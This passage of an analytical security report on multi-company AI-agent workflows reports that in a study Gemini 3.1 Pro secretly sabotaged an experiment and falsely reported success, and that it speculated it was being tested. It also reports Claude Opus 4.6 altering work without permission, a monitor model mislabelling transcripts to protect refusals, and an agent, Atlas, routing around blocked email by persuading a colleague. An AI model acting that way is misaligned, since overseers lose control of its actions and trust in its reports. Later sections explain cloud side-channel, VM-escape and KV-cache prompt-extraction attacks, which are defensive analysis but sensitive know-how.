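| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not given | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
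| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents sent confidential information outside in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. That is encouraging, but each model had only 20 runs, so a model with no leaks could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they developed each scenario by testing it on a few of them.

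Almost all the secret sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the clearest case, it replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros. The experiment ran normally but did nothing, and the agent reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test, so it might behave differently at a real company.

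Other models often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team each time. A team can reverse a change much more easily if it knows about it. An egress policy would have made no difference in either case, since no data left the workflow.

The founder's records are a different problem because the agents were doing what their user asked. They were tools of a malicious insider, as in the DTEX tests. Limiting the agents' access to the records would help, as would keeping a copy that neither the founder nor the agents could change.

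A company might use another AI model to watch for such behaviour, but the monitor can go wrong too. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. When the prompt said a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said the opposite label would be penalised, the rate was 16.7% for the same transcripts. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a usable label. An AI monitor is itself an agent in the workflow and can pass on false information, so there is good reason to follow Brömme's advice and treat an auditing agent's findings as claims that need checking.

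Lynch and colleagues also describe an agent that found another route when controls on outgoing messages worked. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a simulated version of Anthropic, and found evidence that the company's published safety result was misleading. Managers told Atlas to drop the matter. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a discussion channel shared with other companies but could not post there.

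Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post in the channel. It gave her the evidence, kept her informed and helped her word a question about the company's testing method so that it would look routine. She posted it, and researchers at other companies asked for a new test. The ethics of the case are difficult because Atlas had a legitimate concern and warned Jenny about the risk to her job. The security problem is simpler, because the company had restricted what Atlas could send but not what it could persuade a colleague to send. The Strasbourg system would put both Atlas and Jenny behind proxies, because its agents include employees, but Jenny could still read the evidence on her screen and tell somebody about it in person.

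## The co-located attacker and why sharing a cloud widens the attack surface

A co-located attacker starts with only an account with the same cloud provider as the target. Unlike a malicious agent, it has no film and no job in the workflow.

Miller and colleagues are less confident about this attacker than about the other two. They write that an external attacker and a malicious agent "cannot" succeed against their system, but only that the isolation of pods and containers "may" prevent a co-located attacker's exploits. Their caution is justified, because their tests recorded network traffic, and an attacker who reads the sound company's memory from a neighbouring virtual machine doesn't have to send it any. Google's hypervisor was also a more important boundary than the pods and containers, because it separated the film from Google's other customers.

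The argument that sharing a cloud widens the attack surface has five premises:

1. A co-located attacker can do everything a remote attacker can.
2. Sharing adds further ways to attack.
3. The partitions between customers are imperfect.
4. An attacker can get onto the machines that the workflow uses.
5. The workflow's secrets pass through what is shared.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that sharing a cloud widens the attack surface in theory. Whether an attacker could exploit the added surface depends on premises 3, 4 and 5.

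### Degrees of co-location

Co-location comes in degrees, and each row of this table includes the sharing in the rows above it.

| Degree | What the attacker also shares | What a flaw there could give them |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider | Login system, control software | Access to other customers' accounts or machines |
| Same region | Pool of hosts, internal network, storage services | A way to find and approach the workflow's machines |
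| Same physical host | Hypervisor or kernel, main memory, larger caches | The memory of other customers on the host |
| Same processor core | Smallest caches, and the records a core uses to guess what a program will do next | Traces of what the other program has just done |

A processor has several cores, each of which can run programs independently. Many cores can run two programs at once.

An attacker can choose the provider and the region but not the host, because the provider's scheduling program assigns customers' work to machines. Sharing a core with the target is harder still, because large providers such as Amazon and Google avoid running two customers' virtual machines on one core at the same time.

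### A neighbour can do anything a stranger can

An attacker who rents a virtual machine in the same cloud can still attack over the internet, for example by emailing the colour company's agent, guessing passwords or publishing a hostile plug-in.

Having to be a cloud customer doesn't seem to be much of a handicap for an attacker. The provider has a customer's name and payment method on file and can close the account, which makes a customer easier to catch than a stranger and will put off some people. But an attacker can rent the machine through a stolen account and do everything else from another connection.

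### What sharing adds

SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers behind one recent attack told a hacker conference in 2025 that cloud providers' business model is "to provide remote code execution as a service". An outsider normally has to break into somebody else's computer to run code on it, but a cloud customer can do so by paying.

The code then shares hardware, software and a network with other customers. The processor's caches hold data from more than one customer. The hypervisor handles requests from every guest (virtual machine) on the host. The internal network may reach services that the provider does not expose to the internet.

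Shared storage can also leak information. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, so a second reading of the same file is much faster than the first. If two customers' systems rely on the same file, one customer can time how long it takes to read and learn whether the other has used it recently. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measured these timing differences across containers and virtual machines. They appear only where the provider's setup exposes shared files, and the study didn't carry out a complete attack. An attacker who learned that the sound company had opened a particular file also wouldn't get the file itself this way.

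A neighbour can also do damage without learning anything. Serverless services such as Amazon's Lambda run customers' code on demand on machines that the provider picks. In *Kumo*, Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues (2026) simulated a serverless cloud of 512 machines running close to capacity, with an attacker who sent many legitimate requests. Under one scheduling rule, the victim lost more of its own requests as the attacker sent more, but it lost none under another rule. A competitor might use such an attack to delay the studio's film.

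### How a cache gives away a secret

A processor calculates much faster than it can fetch data from main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Reading from the fastest cache takes about a billionth of a second. Reading from main memory can take a hundred times as long, and any program can measure the difference.

Caches are small, so new data pushes out old data. The address of the data determines where in the cache it can go. Suppose a cache has ten slots, and the victim's program has a table with ten entries, one for each slot. The program looks up the entry that matches a secret digit.

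The attacker first fills all ten slots with their own data and waits. When the victim looks up its digit, the entry pushes the attacker's data out of one slot. The attacker then reads their own data back and times each read. Nine reads are fast and the one from slot 7 is slow, so the digit was 7. The attacker never accesses the victim's memory, so the hypervisor has no forbidden request to block.

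This technique is called Prime+Probe. Real caches have thousands of slots and other programs disturb them, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) say in *Bit of a Close Talker* that the technique remains feasible in serverless clouds with some optimisation. Programmers can defeat it by writing code that accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is. Good cryptographic software is written this way, but the colour company's rendering tools probably aren't.

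### Reading another customer's key

Since 2018, researchers have known about attacks that work even if the victim's code is carefully written. These attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and works ahead to save time. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache, and an attacker can then infer that data by timing memory accesses.

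The tables that translate a guest's memory addresses normally confine the guest to its own share of the host's memory. A flaw in older Intel processors, called L1TF, lets a guest bypass this limit. If the guest marks a table entry as invalid, the processor still briefly uses the address in it, skipping the translation that separates guests. The guest can then recover whatever the host holds at that address, provided the data is in the L1, the core's smallest cache.

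Cloud providers responded by emptying the L1 cache at certain points before a guest runs and by keeping different customers off the same core. But the hypervisor still has to run on that core whenever the guest asks it for something. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues exploited this gap in *Rain* with an attack they call L1TF Reloaded. The hypervisor contained a common piece of code that checks whether a position is within a list before looking it up. The processor could guess the outcome of the check and fetch data from far beyond the end of the list. Developers had regarded such code as harmless because it loads the data without revealing it. One of the guest's two threads made the hypervisor load another customer's data into the L1, and the other used L1TF to read it.

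The attacker therefore shares only a host with the victim, never a core. That is enough because the hypervisor can fetch the victim's data from anywhere in the host's memory.

On Google Cloud, the attack stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts. It took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely. The attack leaked about one byte per second, and around half of the bytes were wrong at that speed, so the researchers had to check their results as they went. Noise from other virtual machines did little to hinder it. When the researchers added three that constantly strained the cache, disk and network, the attack succeeded in all ten attempts and took 15.2 hours on average.

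The researchers rented whole hosts and attacked only their own virtual machines, to avoid exposing strangers' data. Amazon and Google confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for premise 3, but it does not test premise 4, because the researchers themselves put the victim next to the attacker.

VMScape, also from 2025, exploits the records a core uses to predict what to run next. A guest can fill these records with misleading entries. The core then mispredicts while running the part of the hypervisor that is an ordinary program on the host, and that program's memory leaks. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack works on all AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, it leaked 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. The key came from the host's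 own software, so VMScape is less direct evidence than L1TF Reloaded of a danger to other customers.

These speeds largely determine what an attacker would steal. An uncompressed 4K frame is about 25 million bytes, so stealing one would take 288 days at one byte per second and nine days at 32. A system prompt of 7,000 tokens, or roughly 28,000 characters, would take about eight hours at the slower speed and 15 minutes at the faster. This kind of attack therefore puts the film at fairly little risk, but it does threaten the keys to the film and the colour company's instructions to its agent.

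### Getting out of the virtual machine

An escape is much faster. A program in a container constantly requests files, memory and network access from the kernel. If an unusual request triggers a flaw that lets the program change the kernel's own memory, it can take control of the kernel and every container that relies on it. A hypervisor is a smaller target than a kernel, but it still provides virtual devices and maintains the tables that confine each guest. A mistake in either can let a guest escape.

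The newest example, from November 2026, is a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM stores the location of each guest's table in a pointer. Some hosts allow nested virtualization, in which a guest runs a virtual machine of its own. When a certain reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM left the pointer aimed at memory that the kernel had already freed. The guest could fill that memory with a forged table, and the processor would follow it to any part of the host's memory.

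The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers rented a virtual machine from the cloud provider DigitalOcean and used the flaw to read about 127 GB of the host's memory. On their own server, they also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. An attacker who could both read and change a host's memory could steal data from other customers on that host and interfere with their work.

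| | L1TF Reloaded | VMScape | CVE-2026-99312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made public** | August 2025 | 2025 | November 2026 |
| **What researchers read** | Another virtual machine's private key | A disk encryption key on the host | About 127 GB of host memory |
| **Speed** | About 1 byte per second | 32 bytes per second | Not given |
| **Conditions** | Older Intel processor | AMD Zen or older Intel processor | AMD processor with nested virtualization on |
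| **Fix** | Corrected hypervisor code; Google also keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's normal reach | Clearing the core's records before the host program resumes | Updated kernel, or nested virtualization off |

The fixes have different drawbacks. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, the VMScape fix slows down mainly workloads that switch often between the guest and the program on the host. Turning off nested virtualization has no drawback unless a customer needs it.

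A reasonable objection to premise 3 is that each flaw affects only some machines, and the conditions in the table support it. Many of the providers that the November researchers surveyed were safe because they hadn't enabled nested virtualization on AMD. In the official ratings of that flaw, the Linux kernel's team scored it 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 and treated it as a way to crash the host. Red Hat's rating looks too low for a shared cloud, given what came out of the DigitalOcean server.

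The frequency of such flaws is the more serious problem. In June 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Арендовал виртуалку*, described ITScape, a Linux flaw that gave the renter of a virtual machine full control of the host and had gone unnoticed for two years. Januscape followed in July, and Le Monde Informatique's *Une vieille faille dans l'hyperviseur KVM menace les serveurs Linux* called it critical. It affected both Intel and AMD processors, according to Krčmář, in *Januscape*. Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, reported another escape from KVM. Even if a company avoids the conditions for one flaw, it can't know what the next will require. The November flaw even came from a 2022 security patch, which fixed a different bug but missed the pointer.

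### Getting onto the same host

The attacker has to be on the same machine as the victim for any of this to work. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, a 2009 study of Amazon's cloud by Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, introduced this problem. According to Shao and colleagues, the 2009 team got onto a victim's machine either by launching many virtual machines or by exploiting the way the scheduler placed machines according to when they started, and then carried out side-channel attacks.

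Shao and colleagues divide an attack into four stages. The attacker learns how the scheduler behaves, uses that knowledge to launch instances (rented machines or functions), checks whether any of them is co-located with the victim, and steals the secret. Most research covers only the last stage, but Shao and colleagues studied the first two.

Random placement gives a useful baseline. Suppose that a region has 10,000 hosts, ten of which run the victim's work, and the attacker launches 500 instances. Each has a 10 in 10,000 chance of landing beside the victim, so it misses with probability 0.999, and:

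P(at least one hit) = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 2,300 instances, the chance rises to 90%. It also rises if the victim's workflow spreads to more hosts. At 40 hosts, an attacker with the original 500 instances has an 86% chance of sharing at least one.

Real schedulers try to reuse machines that have already loaded a customer's code, because starting afresh is slow, and they spread busy functions over more machines. An attacker can learn these patterns by running functions repeatedly and noting which machines they land on. In one design that Shao and colleagues simulated, the scheduler grouped functions that used the same software packages. An attacker who copied the victim's package list succeeded almost every time, while attacks designed for other schedulers never worked. Copying the list needn't require inside knowledge, because companies often disclose the packages they use.

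The researchers then tried Microsoft's serverless service, Azure Functions, with one account as the attacker and another as the victim. They had noticed that Azure tended to put different applications on different machines, so the attacker created 64 applications and sent each a burst of requests. The applications ran on 230 machines on average, and the attacker shared a machine with the victim in all five trials. All the experiments on Azure cost less than $25.

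With only five trials, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The result still suggests that the baseline underestimates the risk to the defender. In earlier tests, one function spread over at most four machines. If the victim used four, random placement would produce the average overlap of 1.8 machines in a pool of only about 500, rather than 10,000.

A real attacker, however, would find it harder to confirm that they shared a machine with the victim. Shao and colleagues controlled the victim's function and had it report which machine it was on, but the studio's agents wouldn't report this to an attacker.

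Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and said it already had defences against side channels. This response is partly fair, since the researchers hadn't stolen anything, but it leaves Microsoft's customers entirely dependent on the partitions between them. L1TF Reloaded had got past another provider's defences earlier the same year.

Making the scheduler more random wouldn't help. In Shao and colleagues' simulations, a random scheduler let the attacker reach 981 of 1,000 servers. They propose a scheduler, Double-Dip, that puts a customer's new work on a host the customer already uses if there is room, and otherwise on the host with the fewest customers. In a simulation with 100 servers and 50 attackers, Double-Dip cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to 31%. With five attackers, the rate fell from 50% to 6%.

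In the later *Kumo* simulations, random placement also did badly, and no co-location occurred under Double-Dip. But the two papers describe Double-Dip in nearly opposite ways. The version in *Kumo* avoids hosts that have recently served the same customer, so the absence of co-location may not apply to the original design.

### What an attacker would find there

The Strasbourg system encrypts the film on disk and in transit between companies. Each agent has to decrypt the film to work on it, so the frames are unprotected in the host's memory, as are the proxy's keys. If the host runs an AI agent, its memory also holds the agent's context and tool credentials. The AI agent may also share a model server or graphics processor with other customers.

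Miller and colleagues ran the film chain on Google's N1 machines with two virtual processors and 7.5 GB of memory. Hertogh and colleagues attacked virtual machines of the same type and size, and all the processors that N1 machines reportedly use have the L1TF flaw. A neighbour who knew the 2025 technique might well have been able to steal a proxy's key in 2020. With the matching certificate and a way to reach the other proxies, the neighbour could then have posed as one of the film companies. Short-lived keys would help, since a key that expires after six hours is usually useless to an attacker who needs fourteen hours to steal it.

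Destroying an agent's virtual machine after each session helps less than the attack's average length of 14.2 hours suggests. The attacker spent 10.9 of those hours preparing on the host, which doesn't require the victim to be there. Finding the victim and taking the key took about 3.3 hours. An agent that runs for ten minutes would probably finish before the attacker could take its key, but one that runs for eight hours might not.

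A provider can also keep secrets out of the parts of the system that customers share. Hertogh and colleagues' attack worked on Amazon's hypervisor too, but it recovered only unimportant data about the host. Amazon had removed its customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor could not load it by mistake. This defence seems better than fixing leaks one at a time, because it doesn't depend on finding them all. It would not stop an attack like November's, though, in which a forged table could point to any part of the host's memory.

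### Whether anyone would bother

VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind L1TF Reloaded, acknowledges why many people doubt that processor attacks matter. The attacks require rare expertise, leak data slowly and work only on a shared machine, and phishing is much easier. This objection is surely right for most thieves most of the time, since someone who can get the sound company's password with a phishing email has no reason to spend 14 hours reading memory.

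However, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it appears. Hertogh and colleagues developed and ran their attack over several months, and neither Amazon's nor Google's monitoring detected it, even though Google had watched for some attacks of this kind since 2018. The November flaw has no reported victims either, but The Hacker News reports that there is no guidance for detecting past attempts. Attacking a neighbour may also be how someone obtains a credential in the first place.

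Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Hypervisor attacks have been rare because few people have the expertise, but that expertise may become more common if AI can supply it.

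A different objection is that a private server may be less secure than a shared cloud. When the November flaw became public, DigitalOcean had already patched its hosts and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Companies running KVM on their own AMD machines had to learn of the problem and update the kernel themselves, or turn off nested virtualization. Google paid Hertogh and colleagues more than $150,000 for their report and added a broader defence. A small effects company can't match that, and its private server may go unpatched for months.

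This objection limits what follows from the five premises but doesn't refute any of them. Sharing a cloud adds ways to attack a workflow, but the workflow may still be safer there than on a contractor's neglected server, which has no co-located attackers but lets a remote attacker use flaws left unpatched since last year. A contractor with good security staff and a very valuable film has a stronger case for leaving the shared cloud.

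### Containers, small virtual machines and dedicated hosts

A company that stays in the cloud can still choose how much it shares with other customers. For example, it can rent a dedicated host, a physical machine that the provider reserves for one customer.

| Remedy | What the workflow still shares with strangers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared kernel | The kernel and all the hardware | One kernel flaw can expose every container |
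| Small virtual machines | The hypervisor and all the hardware | Escapes are rarer, but side channels remain |
| Dedicated host | The provider's control software, network and storage services | Price, and no protection from the customer's own agents |

Containers alone are a poor way to separate strangers, though they may be enough between agents that belong to one company.

Vercel describes small virtual machines as the standard way to run untrusted code for AI agents. Firecracker, Amazon's software for creating them, includes a second barrier, the jailer, meant to contain a guest that escapes. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) described a flaw in the jailer that could let somebody overwrite files on the host. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported that a guest could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might run code on the host. Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо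 в root* (2026) reported that Vercel confirmed a complete escape from a virtual machine to the host in October, a month after Firecracker had withstood a similar test. Small virtual machines are still a large improvement on containers, but a company shouldn't put its most valuable secrets in one and assume that nobody will ever get out.

A dedicated host is safer than a shared one only because it keeps other customers off it. The hardware and software are the same. If the studio put all five companies on one dedicated host, a hijacked effects agent could attack the colour company's virtual machine just as a stranger on a shared host could.

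Shao and colleagues estimate the price of running a service that handles 30 million short requests a year. At Amazon, serverless computing would cost $17.18 a month and the cheapest dedicated host $323.28. At Microsoft, the figures are $33.30 and $444.03. Paying 13 to 19 times as much is hard to justify for an agent that answers occasional questions. It is easier to justify for rendering a film, because an effects company can keep a whole machine busy for weeks. A studio could reasonably require dedicated hosts for the companies that handle its unreleased footage and leave the agents that schedule meetings on shared hosts, provided those agents hold no keys to the footage.

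## Sharing model servers, GPUs and agent platforms

A dedicated host keeps strangers off the effects company's processors, but the company's AI agent probably uses a language model that runs on a provider's servers, which also handle requests from many other customers. A stranger who opens an account with that provider may be co-located with the company on a model server without renting a machine.

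Customers can also share a gateway, which passes their requests on to model providers, or an agent platform, which runs their agents. In these systems, the only barrier between customers may be a check on which account a stored item belongs to. If that check is missing, an attacker may be able to access another customer's items without bypassing any other protection.

### Why a repeated text gets a faster answer

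Before a language model writes the first word of a reply, it processes every token of the request. For each token it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it stores in the key-value cache and uses again whenever it produces another token. The numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it, so a server normally reuses them for another request only when the two requests are identical from the first token up to that one. The identical beginning is called a prefix.

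Reusing already processed text saves a lot of computation for AI agents, because their programs send the whole context back to the model at every turn. Sharing between customers saves more, because two companies with the same coding assistant may send the same thousands of tokens of instructions, and the server can process them once for both.

The second company then gets its first word sooner, which reveals that someone else has sent the same text. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that finding 4,096 tokens in the cache saves about 300 milliseconds on one type of GPU, the kind of processor that runs most language models. Suppose everything else takes 50 milliseconds, and a stranger sends the server what looks like the studio's confidential 4,096-token brief. If the first word takes 350 milliseconds, nobody has used the brief recently, but if it takes 50, somebody has,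 so the brief is probably genuine. Only the stranger's first attempt is reliable, because it puts the brief in the cache.

In principle, the stranger could also recover text they don't have. Suppose they know everything in a prompt up to a four-digit code, and each digit is one token. Finding the code takes up to 10,000 attempts if they have to guess all four digits at once, but at most 40 if the server reveals each correct digit separately. With k candidates for each of n tokens, the maximum falls from kⁿ to kn.

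This is harder on real servers. A cached prefix of 1,024 tokens saves about 68 milliseconds, so one extra token saves less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is very hard to measure over the internet. Some servers also store text in blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess saves no time until all 16 tokens in a block are right.

### Recovering another customer's prompt

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptPeek, an attack that avoids the timing problem by using the order in which replies arrive. SGLang, the server software they tested, compares requests token by token and serves the waiting requests with the longest stored prefix first.

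Suppose the victim's prompt begins "The film ends in Oslo" and the attacker has recovered the first four words. The attacker uses a language model on their own computer to generate three guesses for the next word: "Paris", "Oslo" and "Rome". They send these guesses between two batches of filler requests. Each filler request contains the four known words followed by the same unlikely symbol. Once the server has processed some of the filler, the remaining filler requests match five stored tokens. The correct guess also matches five, so it keeps its place between the two batches. The wrong guesses match only four, so the server moves them to the back of the queue.

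On a single GPU running Llama 2 13B, PromptPeek recovered all or part of 99% of prompts when the attacker knew the template around the secret, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. On the most irregular prompts, from an online marketplace, an attacker with no prior knowledge recovered 56 of 180 in full and parts of another 102. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports 100% success for PromptPeek and two related attacks, which is more than PromptPeek's own results support.

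Recovering only part of a prompt can still do harm. PromptPeek took 60 requests to extract the user's gender, age, weight and height from a prompt asking for a diet and exercise plan.

PromptPeek works only if the server keeps the victim's text in memory long enough, the attacker can observe some effect of a match, and the provider lets the attacker send many requests. It needed an average of 18 to 212 guesses per token, depending on the type of prompt and what the attacker already knew. With more than 200 simultaneous users, it recovered shorter pieces because new requests pushed the victim's text out of memory. The experiments also used only one server, whereas in a large cloud the attacker's requests might go to a different GPU from the victim's.

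### Attacking a system that retrieves documents

A retrieval system searches a collection for documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The prompt often begins with something private, such as the user's profile, so two customers' prompts can differ from the first token even if they contain the same document. PromptPeek would recover nothing from such prompts unless the attacker could first guess the private beginning.

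Some newer servers can reuse a document's stored keys and values wherever the document appears in a prompt. They recalculate some of them where the document meets the private text, because the stored ones reflect different preceding words. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpliceLeak, an attack that exploits this recalculation. The attacker first uses response times to estimate the length of the private text, then guesses its last token. A correct guess lets the server skip some recalculation and answer sooner. In one example, the first word took about 42 milliseconds to arrive after a correct guess and 180 after a wrong one. The attacker then works backwards through the private text.

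SpliceLeak succeeded in every test, but the tests were easier than a real attack. In 65 of them, the attacker recovered the last ten tokens of a private text, using 63 requests per token to choose among 21 candidates. The researchers always included the true token among the candidates so they could test the timing signal separately from the guessing. They acknowledge that free-form text would need much longer candidate lists.

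In the other 60 tests, the attacker had to pick a private detail, such as a disease, from a short list. In the paper's example, a correct guess made the attacker's prompt match the victim's from the first token. Ordinary prefix sharing could have produced the same result, so this is weak evidence for the new attack.

The attacker also has to share the server's stored documents with the victim and know which document the victim retrieved. Knowing the document is easy if, for example, many law firms consult the same statutes. The length estimate may be a bigger obstacle, because it was accurate to within 30 tokens and the guessing stage needs the exact length. An attacker might have to try about 60 lengths.

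### Separate caches and selective sharing

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal. The server can do this by salting, which means adding a secret value for each account to the label of each stored text, so that identical texts from two customers have different labels. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers already limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

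Separate caches make the server repeat work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they increased the time to the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

Their alternative, SafeKV, shares only text that seems harmless. It treats every new block as private while detectors examine it in the background. The detectors are simple rules for things like phone numbers, a small language model for less obvious private information, and a larger model for doubtful cases. If an approved block later receives suspicious requests, SafeKV makes it private again. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the added delay by up to 41% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests. The benefit depends on how much customers' texts overlap. In three datasets,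 reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

Sun and Xiao object that harmless text can still reveal something private. For example, the fact that a particular person has just retrieved a public article about pancreatic cancer might be a secret. In their test, an attacker who knew when the victim had asked a question identified, in 85% to 97% of cases, which of four passages the system had retrieved. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

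A provider might instead share everything and delay the fast replies until they look like slow ones. This fails because the server still finishes its work early and moves on to the next request in the queue. When Sun and Xiao's server found 1,024 tokens in its cache, all 16 requests queued behind that one finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can put their own short requests in the queue and watch when those finish. Sun and Xiao measure the result by the attacker's advantage:

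advantage = P(answers "cached" when the text is cached) − P(answers "cached" when it is not)

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1, one test of a text of at least 256 tokens scored 0.98 or more with the server at up to half its capacity. Random delays reduced the score to 0.1 only when they averaged between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, which would cancel much of the benefit of the cache.

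Even an attack with a high advantage can give unreliable positive answers when few of the candidate texts are in the cache. If only one in 1,000 is, Sun and Xiao's results guarantee only that at least 14% of positive answers are right. They also tested their own servers, and it might be harder to tell what a commercial service has cached.

Their more general mathematical result is that any benefit a customer can observe from other customers' text also gives that customer information about that text. Let ε be the largest advantage the provider allows, k the number of other accounts using a text, and R the longest wait that counts. Sharing the text can change a customer's average wait by at most Rkε. If R is one second, k is 10 and ε is 0.001, the average wait can fall by at most 10 milliseconds. If ε is zero, the customer gains nothing, although the provider may still save energy. The proof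 covers the relevant case, accounts within ordinary rate limits.

SpliceLeak proposes two changes to the server instead of separate caches. The first is to do the full recalculation at every join, which turned a gap of 138 milliseconds into one of about 9 milliseconds in the opposite direction. An attacker might still be able to measure that gap over many attempts. The second is to pad private text to a whole number of blocks to hide its length. Padding added 7.5 tokens on average in the paper's test with 16-token blocks, but the paper's attack used 256-token chunks, where the average would be about 128.

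A separate cache seems worthwhile for the studio's brief, even though the first word of the reply takes longer to arrive. A shared cache is better suited to text that every customer of a coding assistant sends anyway.

### Data left behind in a GPU

A GPU can also keep a program's data by accident. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs made by Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPUs have small, fast areas of local memory where programs keep intermediate results. The affected GPUs didn't clear these areas between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left. The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user of the same GPU.

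The researchers did not find the flaw in the Nvidia, Intel and Arm GPUs they tested. To exploit it, an attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, which someone who only sends questions to a model provider can't do. The danger was therefore greater for a company that rented part of an affected GPU than for a customer of a typical commercial model service.

### When a gateway merges its customers

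Separate caches protect customers only if the provider can tell the customers apart. A gateway may send all its customers' requests through its own account, so the provider treats them as one customer with one cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) found this at OpenRouter, a popular gateway, with all three model providers tested. The caches stayed separate when customers connected directly to the provider or supplied their own provider keys.

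Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, traced the cause with a sequence of four requests. Customer A sends a new random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated. The provider reports how many tokens of each request it read from the cache, so B doesn't need to time anything. They ran the test on five open-source gateways with one shared OpenAI account, and every gateway returned counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The first 1,408 shows that B's request read text from the cache that A's request had stored. Tests with Anthropic's models produced the same pattern.

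On one OpenRouter route, text leaked between accounts in all five tests that used OpenRouter's own provider account and in none of the five that used customers' own keys. Of 28 popular models available through OpenRouter, the researchers found that 12 had at least one leaking route, one showed no leak on the route tested, and 15 were inconclusive or untested.

Most of these results show only that an attacker can check for a text they already have. On one commercial route, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive words they had planted, choosing each from a list of four. This shows that recovery can work, but identifying one of 65,536 (4⁸) possible sequences falls far short of reading an arbitrary prompt.

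A large gateway can't always fix this by giving each customer a separate domain at the provider. Anthropic, for example, limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more than 100 customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace. A gateway can instead label each request with the customer it belongs to. If the label comes after the public instructions that many customers share, customers can still reuse those instructions. Sun, Cai and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%, which seems a small price for a gateway that handles confidential work.

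### How one customer can interrupt another

Customers of a gateway can also share its record of which model services are failing. When a service returns an error, the gateway may stop using it for a few seconds, called a cooldown, so that other customers don't try a broken service. But one customer can cause an error that has nothing to do with the others.

In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. In one attack, a customer exceeded their own request limit, then sent more requests naming the services another customer relied on. LiteLLM rejected those requests without contacting the services, but still recorded the services as failing. Two rejected requests were enough to divert the other customer to a backup. The attacker needed the services' internal identifiers, which the researchers supplied.

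In the other attack, a customer used up a service's capacity with requests that LiteLLM accepted. The capacity soon recovered, but the cooldown continued to block everyone else. With LiteLLM's default five-second cooldown, the interruption lasted about 12 times as long as the attack, and with a 40-second cooldown, 98 times as long. Repeating the attack takes little traffic. In a separate run without individual request limits, bursts that took up about 1.5% of the time blocked 148 of another customer's 219 attempts.

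Suppose the effects company requires its gateway to use only European servers. If the gateway has put all of them in cooldown, it must either send the company's requests elsewhere or refuse them. Gao and colleagues tested both settings 20 times. Sending requests elsewhere broke the customer's rule every time, and refusing them denied service every time.

An interruption can also change a decision. Gao and colleagues had five agents vote on multiple-choice questions. One was the attacker, which always voted for the same answer. When the other four were blocked, the attacker's answer won on all eight questions where another answer had won before. Requiring at least three votes prevented this, but the group then reached no decision on any question.

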